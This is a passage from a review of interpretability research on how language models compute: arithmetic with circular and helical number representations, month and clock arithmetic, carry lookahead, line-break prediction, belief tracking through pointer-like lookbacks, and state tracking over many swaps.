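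| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix had most of the effect of the full activation and beat all the other approximations. It also worked on numbers left out when the researchers estimated *C*, whereas a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely. These tests are good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add.

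The helix did worse than the nine main directions on division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0. The last result is surprising, since the answer is *a*. GPT-J's representation of numbers probably has other structure that it uses for these tasks and that the formula doesn't capture.

### Addition in GPT-J, layer by layer

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The model first forms a helix for each number at that number's token. A few of its attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, then copy both helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a new helix for *a* + *b*, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

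The division at layer 19 comes from two measurements. From layers 14 to 18, the helix for *a* + *b* describes the MLP outputs increasingly well, and these outputs affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the MLPs affect the answer more directly. Relatively few parts of the model matter much. Twenty of the 448 attention heads reproduced about 84% of the heads' total effect. When Kantamneni and Tegmark held all but about 1% of the neurons at their average values, the model still got 80% of its test sums right.

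The step that combines the helices is the most important and the least understood. The researchers suspect that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 do this using the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation. They showed that a helix for the sum appears and that later layers use it, but they did not show that GPT-J rotates one number by the angle of the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect on the answer, and they think Llama probably uses modified or additional methods. Other researchers describe arithmetic in such models as a bag of heuristics, many simple rules that jointly favor the right answer, instead of a single algorithm.

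GPT-J's mistakes fit the circles. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The answers that were 10 too low were no more strongly associated with sums that require a carry than other mistakes were, so forgotten carries don't seem to explain them. On the circles, the wrong answers closest to the correct one are those off by 10, and GPT-J's final scores had a clear period of 10. Zhou and colleagues reported that all the addition errors they saw from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also multiples of 10. This is weaker evidence, because they could not look inside those models and a system that added in columns could make the same errors by mishandling a carry.

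*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found multiplication errors in small models that suggest a period-2 feature. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Two other Qwen models showed a weaker effect, and the Llama and Gemma models showed none. The researchers examined only the models' answers, so the link to circles remains a hypothesis.

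Kantamneni and Tegmark also considered why a model would use circles when it could add lengths along a line, as you can with a ruler. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.997). But adding positions on that line gave the right answer to fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. They suggest that the circles protect the answer against noise.

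### Six months after August

Llama 3.1 8B also represents the months of the year on a circle, with twelve positions in calendar order. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, to find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 on the same base-10 circles it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February, instead of moving halfway around the circle of months.

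The first sign of this was the model's accuracy. For intervals of up to one full cycle, Llama got 82% of questions about months right, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours on a 24-hour clock. When the researchers included intervals of up to two cycles, it got every month question right if the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% if the count passed December. The step from December to January is like any other on a circle of twelve, so a model that rotated around the circle should be equally accurate on both kinds of question.

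The researchers traced the calculation to the MLP in layer 18, at the last token of the question. Just before this MLP, they could change the starting month or the interval separately by patching a small part of the residual stream. Just after it, the residual stream contained the information about the answer. A circle of months for the answer did not reliably appear at that token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined its inputs.

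Patching between tasks gave the most direct evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months. The expected answer was then February, whatever the question. Across many such pairs, the model gave the expected month about as often as it answered ordinary month questions correctly. The best success rate was at least 40% on each of the three calendar and clock tasks.

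In the reverse experiment, copying activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model favor 14, the sum before it is converted into a month. This kind of patch produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, possibly because the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with months. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but their patches produced different numbers, so the model had not yet wrapped the sum around the year. Even when Llama got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

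Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP, do much of the adding for all four tasks. The researchers first switched off all the neurons in that MLP except these 28, and then switched off only the 28. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for intervals of up to one cycle and for sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

| Task | All neurons on | Only the 28 on | The 28 off |
|---|---|---|---|
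| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 |

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds an arrow with a fixed direction to its group's circle, and its activation sets the arrow's length. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows in the period-5 group add up to an arrow that points roughly at 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off only these moved probability from the right answer to neighboring numbers.

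Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of signals, as the Clock algorithm requires. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the interval. On plain addition, the neurons don't divide their inputs this clearly, so this only partly answers the question Kantamneni and Tegmark left open.

The researchers also tried to steer the model by moving its activations to new positions on circles they had identified from addition alone. On average, this shifted the answer to the intended month, weekday or hour. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and results varied a good deal between questions. Steering "three months after January" mostly failed. Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, describes the account as "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The patching experiments are stronger evidence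 because they used activations the model had produced itself.

Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how Llama numbers weekdays. In the patching experiments it seemed to treat Monday as 5, but steering worked best when Saturday was 0. They also did not study how the model gets from 14 to February. It did poorly when they asked it directly for remainders after dividing by 12.

### Shape and computation

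Llama represents the twelve months on a circle, but it does not find future months by moving around that circle, at least in the step that combines the month with the interval. Someone who had seen only the circle could reasonably have concluded otherwise. The shape of a representation limits what a model can easily compute from it, but is not enough to tell which computation the model performs. The small networks that Zhong and colleagues studied are another example, since both kinds placed numbers on circles and then seemed to combine them differently.

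A visible pattern may not contain usable information. Fu and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and also in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same data. The LSTM's number embeddings had a stronger period-10 pattern than the transformer's, but a linear probe predicted the last digit from them no better than chance. The embeddings of numbers with the same last digit differed so much in other ways that the groups for different digits overlapped.

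Llama's circle of months resembles a familiar human picture of the year, but Llama does not use it to count forward. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 and turns 14 back into February. A person might well choose this method, but the way Llama adds 8 and 6 is unfamiliar.

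## Is this an algorithm or a set of shortcuts, and where does it fail?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that two Llama 3 models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each cover some problems and favor some answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, found the helix in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and adding by rotation seems to be a single procedure that should work for any two numbers. The difference matters because a correct algorithm keeps working on new problems, while a collection of rules may work only on the problems its rules handle well.

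### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues tested the four basic arithmetic operations with bare problems such as "226-68=", using numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in one token. They used activation patching on Llama 3 8B and found a circuit much like GPT-J's, in which a few attention heads copy the inputs to the last token and later MLPs produce the answer.

To measure how much this circuit explains, the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages and calculated its "faithfulness":

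*F* = [*s*(circuit) − *s*(nothing)] / [*s*(model) − *s*(nothing)]

Here *s* is the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any token, when only the parts in brackets work normally. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 96% over the four operations. This differs from accuracy, because the right answer can score close to the top token and still not be the model's output. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to keep faithfulness high.

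The researchers then plotted each important neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another, active when the result is a multiple of 8, raises the scores of numbers such as 192 and 384. A third, active when the two numbers are equal, raises the score of 0.

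Many such rules apply to 226 − 68 at once, so no single neuron has to identify the answer. Suppose that, besides the neuron for 150 to 180, one neuron raises the scores of results with a 5 in the tens place and another raises the scores of results that end in 8. All three then raise the score of 158, while only two raise the score of 157 or of 168, and only one raises the score of 175.

The model also doesn't need a memorized table of sums. Levy and Geva (2025) point out in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that Llama 3 8B can add seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time. There are around 10^14 such problems, far more than its training text could contain.

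Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule on a list they wrote by hand. A neuron matched a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with the problems the rule covers. This test is demanding only for narrow rules. "The first number is even" covers half of all problems, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with it by about 50%. The 91% is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and the case for shortcuts depends more on what happened when the researchers switched neurons off.

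Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved most of the affected problems, partly because other rules covered them too. In a more direct test, the researchers used only the numbers in a problem and its right answer to predict which neurons should matter, then switched those off. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules.

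The researchers also looked at when the rules appear. Small networks trained on modular addition first memorize their training pairs and later switch to computing with circles, so a language model might go through a similar change. The researchers found no sign of one in saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually, and at every stage switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. But Pythia is a poor model for studying this because, with numbers up to 300, it got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. An earlier mechanism could also have appeared and disappeared before step 23,000.

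### The same neurons, described twice

Researchers have mostly treated the circles and the heuristics as rival explanations. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier studies this way, listing Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix as evidence for an algorithm and the similar waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2 as evidence for heuristics. The boundary between the two is evidently not sharp.

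A little trigonometry shows why. Suppose a neuron reads the position of a sum *s* on a circle with period *T*, and responds most strongly to a preferred value *c*. Its input is then proportional to

cos(360° × (*s* − *c*) / *T*)

With *T* = 10 and *c* = 5, this is 1 for sums that end in 5 and 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6. If the neuron becomes active only above 0.9, it follows the rule "the sum ends in 5". With *T* = 100, *c* = 65 and a threshold of 0.95, it follows the rule "the sum is between 60 and 70", but is also active for sums between 160 and 170. So a neuron whose input comes from a circle can look like a heuristic if you plot only when it is active. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the inputs to individual GPT-J neurons with their helices.

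The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are the best evidence that "algorithm" and "set of shortcuts" can both describe the same neurons. One of them combines a signal for starting times that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, with a signal for intervals that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as six or eleven hours. This rule is a typical heuristic on its own, but it is also part of an organized calculation, because the neuron belongs to the period-5 group, whose outputs together give the sum's position on one circle.

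The two accounts still differ. The neuron for multiples of 8 fits none of the periods that Feucht and colleagues found. They studied only addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix also explained multiplication and division less well than addition. Models may add largely with circles and rely on a looser mixture of rules for other operations.

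Models may not all learn the same method for addition. Fu and colleagues trained models on addition from scratch and found that circular representations reliably appeared when answers spanned several tokens. When the answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representations varied with the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training.

### Rules that generalize and rules that do not

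"Shortcut" often means a rule tied to the superficial form of a question, but the arithmetic neurons are more general than that. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as bare symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied by format. Llama 3 8B, for example, got 75% of multiplications right as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems. But many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats and were necessary in each.

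The researchers then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. This evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because activations from a successful run may already contain the answer. The neurons' roles also varied somewhat between formats, with an average of only 31% matching exactly the same types of rule in all three.

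A clearer example of a shortcut comes from Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A reliable method is to convert both to the same unit and compare 110 cm with 120 cm. On a logarithmic scale, the difference is

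log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ −0.04

where 0.01 and 1 are the sizes of a centimeter and a meter in meters. The negative result means that 1.2 m is larger. A cruder method is to note that 110 is the larger number and the meter is the larger unit, and to weigh these two cues against each other. This works when both cues favor the same answer or one difference is much bigger than the other, but not when they nearly cancel out.

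The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close. A model that converted units imprecisely would show the same pattern, so the researchers also tried to predict which answer each model preferred. In Qwen3-4B, for close comparisons of metric lengths, the true difference explained 2% of the variation in the model's preferences. Two cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76%. Interventions on the parts of the activations that represent these cues also changed the answers more reliably than interventions on the parts that represent each quantity's size in a common unit. The interventions on size still worked better than chance, so the models may do some conversion too.

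Heuristics can be a complete method for addition, even if a model carries them out imperfectly, because a model that gets the last digit right and estimates the sum closely enough will always add correctly. Comparing quantities only by which number and which unit are larger would fail on some questions even if the model made no mistakes, because those two facts don't always determine which quantity is larger.

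### A carry from two digits away

Some models add with a rule that ignores some of the information needed for a correct answer. Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2 models use one token per digit, so they write the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer first, even though it can depend on a carry that starts in the units. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that the models look only one digit ahead, to the tens.

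In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the answer begins with 3 unless the units produce a carry. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the units carry a 1 to the tens, which become 10 and carry a 1 to the hundreds, giving 402. A model that uses only the tens digits to predict the carry into the hundreds cannot tell whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. It can tell for 147 + 293, because the tens add up to 13 and produce a carry whatever the units are.

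If the tens digits add up to *t*, the carry into the hundreds is *t*/10 rounded down, or (*t* + 1)/10 rounded down if the units produce a carry. The two values differ only when *t* = 9. Baeumel and colleagues propose that the model guesses in that case, and predict that it will get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. They treat all 19 possible values of *t* as equally common. But 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so for random numbers the prediction should be about 95%.

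Gemma 2 2B got 92.2% of first digits right, Mistral 7B 94.0% and Gemma 2 9B 98.8%. These averages give little information about the method, so the researchers also tested 100 sums of each of five kinds. The table shows the percentage of correct first digits.

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
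| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 77 | 68 | 94 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 75 | 80 | 100 |

The Mistral and Gemma models had trouble where the hypothesis predicts. They still did better than the 50% expected from guessing, especially Gemma 2 9B, so they probably have some information about the units digit. Similarly, when Mistral and Gemma 2 9B were about to write the hundreds digit, probes recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time, which is poor but may be better than the 10% expected by chance.

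An intervention on Gemma 2 9B supports the idea that the model uses the tens digits to anticipate a carry. The researchers took neurons that earlier work had linked to the tens digit and copied their activations from sums like 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, into sums like 347 + 231, where they do not. The probability of the correct first digit (5 in this example) fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of the next digit up (6) rose by almost as much.

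Llama 3 8B avoided the problem with three-digit answers because it writes them as one token, but it had the same problem with six-digit answers, which take two. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry that starts in the tens passes through the hundreds and changes the last digit of the first token. On sums like this, the much larger Llama 3 70B got that digit right 48% of the time, compared with 67% when the carry started in the hundreds and 79% when there was no carry.

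Looking one digit ahead is less useful when a sum has more numbers, because the carry can take more values. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible digit totals leave it uncertain. As the researchers put more numbers in each sum, the accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma models fell roughly as the hypothesis predicts, but it fell further than predicted with eight or more numbers.

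### Close in digits, far in value

Levy and Geva found that Llama 3 8B makes different errors in addition from a person estimating a sum, whose wrong answers are usually near the right one. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model from 2024, also tended to miss by multiples of 10 when it added 15 numbers.

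Comparisons between plain numbers gave similar results. Levy and Geva asked Llama which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. A model that compared the numbers' sizes should be most accurate when the hundreds differ, because the gap is largest. By contrast, closeness mattered a great deal in Sasaki and colleagues' results, perhaps because the two cues conflict for close quantities in different units.

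Levy and Geva's explanation is that the model represents each digit separately, on its own circle with ten positions. Probes built on this assumption recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time, while a probe that assumed one circle for the whole number almost always failed. The units circle is the same as the period-10 circle in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, but the tens circle puts 50 and 59 at the same point, whereas their period-100 circle puts them 32 degrees apart.

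Both descriptions predict answers that are wrong by 10, so the errors do not show which one is right. Interventions gave only modest support for the idea that Llama stores each digit separately. Levy and Geva tried to move one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. They got exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time and came close in about half the cases. Llama may therefore store numbers in more than one way.

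### Which models researchers have traced

The models behind these findings are small, old or both. GPT-J dates from 2021, and most of the others have between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. Recent papers can still study old models. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) traced arithmetic in GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from 2022, which got at most 12% of problems with three numbers right.

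Researchers also tested the models without written reasoning or tools, so they had to answer immediately. A model that can write out its working can add from right to left and record each carry, so it never has to look ahead. A model with a calculator does not have to add. The failures are evidence of how particular models add in a single pass. A 2024 model's failure on 147 + 255 is not evidence of the limits of frontier AI systems of late 2026, which prove major mathematical theorems. Newer models may use the same rules more precisely or add in some other way, and we cannot tell which from these studies.

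## Do tasks other than arithmetic show unfamiliar methods?

Researchers have traced unfamiliar methods in at least three other tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line of text by rotating one curve until it lines up with another. Several open models answer questions about a character's beliefs by following stored pointers. Small models trained to track a long series of swaps combine the swaps in groups instead of one at a time. Some parts of these methods clearly differ from what people do, but nobody has made the comparison for most parts.

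### Breaking a line without seeing it

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model trained on them has to predict where the lines break. A person can see how much space is left on a line, but a model receives only token identifiers, which do not show how many characters each token contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

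In the paper's main example, the lines are about 50 characters wide, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters with its space and period, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

The model first estimates how many characters the line already has. Several attention heads in the first layer respond to how many tokens have passed since the last line break. In effect, they multiply that number by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads predict the character count with an *R*² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers predict it with an *R*² of 0.97.

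The residual stream represents the count as a position on a curve. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. In three of those dimensions, the curve looks like a helix, much like GPT-J's representation of numbers. A curve that bends through a few dimensions can keep 150 counts distinguishable in a small space. A straight line would have to be very long to do this, and a separate direction for each count would take up 150 dimensions.

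The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. An attention head that the researchers call a boundary head rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Attention is strongest between vectors that line up, so this head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

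Experiments that altered the model's activations support this account. Removing the six-dimensional representation of the character count from an early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also used the mechanism to cause a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of changes to code, where it marks a place where a line count might start. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, stopped the model from predicting the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or separators, and strings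 that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the model with animal brains. Ten features respond to different ranges of the count, as place cells in a mouse's brain respond to different locations. Other features respond to a particular distance from the end of the line, as boundary cells respond to a particular distance from a wall. The ranges widen as the count grows, which also happens when animals perceive numbers. The researchers describe these parallels as suggestive but imperfect. They did not record from any brain, and overlapping detectors may simply be a good way for any network to represent a position.

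The model differs from people most clearly in its input, because people see the remaining space and the model has to reconstruct it from identifiers. Nobody has tested whether people's sense of that space involves anything like the rotating curves.

Other models have similar curves, but not always at the same depth. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and found that size alone did not determine which models could predict the line breaks. GPT-2 XL predicted 20% correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%. In the models T-Tech probed, the character count was never easiest to read in the first two layers, and in Gemma 3 4B it was easiest at layer 18. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a clear spiral in Gemma 3 4B only at layers 18 to 22, although removing the count did more damage in the first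 few layers. The spiral may therefore not show where the model counts.

The curve also has a limited range. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), activations fit a helix well for counts up to 150 but much less well from 151 to 300.

### Pointers to what a character believes

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sally expects to find the marble in the basket. Language models can also pass such tests. Their answers sound like social understanding, so it matters how they reach them.

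In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used simpler stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the 80-layer model they studied most closely, answered about 95% of such questions correctly.

The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then uses these labels, which Prakash and colleagues call ordering IDs, as pointers. In computing, a pointer gives the location of information instead of the information itself. The model puts one copy of a label next to information it may need later, as an address, and another copy at a later token, as a pointer. When an attention head matches the pointer to the address, it brings the information forward to the later token. The researchers call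 this a lookback.

The model answers the question about Bob with two lookbacks. At the token "beer", it has stored the address "first character, first container" together with the label "first drink". It uses the words "Bob" and "bottle" in the question to form a pointer that matches this address, and so retrieves "first drink". It then uses that label as a pointer to retrieve the word "beer".

To test this, the researchers took a story in which the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. They paired it with a story that had different drinks and the characters in the opposite order, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activation at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so the activation contained the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which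 was the first drink in the coffee story but not the right answer in either story. This is strong evidence for a pointer, because copying a stored word could not have produced "beer". The results held across 80 pairs of stories, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, a third lookback lets the model use those actions to answer a question about Bob. The researchers could not determine exactly what information this lookback carries.

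The stories demand less social understanding than the Sally test. The prompt included the rule that characters believe only what they do or see, and an instruction to answer "unknown" otherwise. Each character either knew what a container held or had no belief about it, so the model never had to represent a false belief. The main experiments therefore show how a model retrieves who did what. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same method on BigToM, a set of more varied stories that includes false beliefs. On those stories, however, the model stored the pointers in different parts of its activation space.

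Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied false beliefs, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found one group of attention heads, in layers 29 to 35 of 48, that responds when a belief no longer matches the world. Another group, mostly in later layers, retrieves the answer. When they removed the mismatch signal from false-belief stories, the later heads attended more to the object's current location than to its old one, so the signal also works somewhat like a pointer.

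The mismatch heads also affect answers in tasks that don't involve minds. The researchers ran the same tests with outdated photographs, and with Python code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. Each head's effect on the answer correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.90 between beliefs and code. A steering direction taken from photographs shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than one taken from beliefs. Steering transferred less well to the other tasks. On code, for example, the belief direction had 36% of the effect of the direction taken from code.

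Brain imaging studies have found that a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs or maps, which suggests that people have some mechanisms specialized for thinking about minds. The model seems to rely more on general mechanisms. This is reasonable evidence that the model and people differ, although they were not compared in a matched experiment. The brain studies measured the activity of whole regions, and some of their results are disputed. Sahin and colleagues also did not rule out further belief-specific steps in the model.

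No similar comparison exists for the pointers, and people might also track a story by the order in which its characters appear. Prakash and colleagues warn against treating their findings as evidence of human-like cognition, but the findings are equally weak evidence against it.

Lookbacks may also be only part of the method. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) distinguishes where a model holds a value from the mechanism that selects between belief and reality. It also reports a second route to the same value without a lookback.

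### Why fixed depth favors parallel methods

In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several cups, swaps the cups many times and asks where the ball is. The obvious method is to update the arrangement after every swap:

*q*(*t*) = δ(*q*(*t* − 1), σ(*t*))

Here *q*(*t*) is the arrangement after *t* swaps, σ(*t*) is the latest swap, and δ is the rule for applying it. Each update depends on the previous one, and a transformer layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so this method takes roughly one layer per swap. A 12-layer model could not follow 100 swaps this way in a single forward pass.

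Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a much shallower method always exists. Suppose cups A, B and C stand in a row, and someone swaps the first two, the last two, the first two again and the last two again. Step by step, the order goes from ABC to BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. But swapping the first two cups and then the last two always moves the first cup to the end, whichever cups they are. The network can work this out for both pairs of swaps at the same time and then combine the results. Moving the first cup to the end twice turns ABC into CAB.

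The next layer can combine groups of four, the one after that groups of eight, and so on. If *C*(*t*, *l*) is the combined effect of the last 2^*l* swaps up to position *t*, then

*C*(*t*, *l*) = *C*(*t* − 2^(*l* − 1), *l* − 1), followed by *C*(*t*, *l* − 1)

With this method, 100 swaps take 7 rounds and 1,000 take 10. It works because the swaps can be grouped in any way without changing the result, as long as they stay in order. Liu and colleagues showed that the same approach works for any process with a finite number of states, using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps.

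Some processes need even fewer layers. For example, a model can tell whether a light is on after many flips of a switch by using one attention layer to add up the flips and an MLP to check whether the total is odd. But Liu and colleagues proved that no fixed number of layers can track five or more objects through any sequence of rearrangements, however long, unless a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is false.

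A model may have enough layers to do a few steps in order, so fixed depth does not force a parallel method on every problem. But a step-by-step method runs out of layers much sooner as sequences get longer, and training on long sequences favors methods that fit within the available layers. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 processes with 100 steps each. For every process, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) still lists as an open question when training leads to one kind of shortcut instead of another.

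### Which parallel method do models learn?

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, most often the 12-layer Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Some models learned a method that closely resembles the grouping described above. Others first computed whether the sequence amounted to an odd or an even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then used grouping to find the answer among the rest.

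Li and colleagues tested for these methods by changing the first rearrangement in a sequence and then restoring the original activations for the first part of the sequence, one layer at a time. The part of the sequence that a model no longer needed grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, whereas step-by-step tracking would have made it grow by one position per layer. The accuracy of probes for the final arrangement also rose roughly exponentially. They found no evidence of step-by-step tracking, but they note that other methods could produce the same patterns.

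The odd-or-even step was visible in attention patterns. In a model that used it on three objects, one attention head gave significantly more attention to odd rearrangements at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while in a model that used only grouping, no head did so at more than about 3%. Models that used only grouping generally did better on long sequences. Which method a model learned depended on its architecture and earlier training, and sometimes just on the order of the training examples.

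Parallel methods can fail on inputs that a step-by-step method would handle. Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained to track whether a switch was on or off became less accurate when the number of flips was unusual for their training data, probably because they had learned to count flips and had rarely seen those totals. An LSTM, which updates a stored state at every step, remained perfectly accurate, as did a transformer trained to write down intermediate states, with a bias towards recent ones.

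Li and colleagues studied small models trained for this task. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, 2026) studied larger models reading ordinary sentences, such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". These models did not seem to keep a running record of what each box contained. Just before CodeLlama-13B named the contents of a box, probes for whether an object was in that box were almost 90% accurate (chance was 50%). Probes for where each mentioned object was among all seven boxes stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%).

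Once the question named a box, the models gathered the relevant objects in parallel rather than working through the changes layer by layer. They did this with something like the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found. When an object was removed, the models gave it a tag that made its name a less likely answer, whichever box the question was about. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of mistakes, which the models then made. These results may differ from Li and colleagues' because these sentences name every object, so a model can search the text for it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues more generally that transformers can often replace tracking with retrieval because the whole input stays available.

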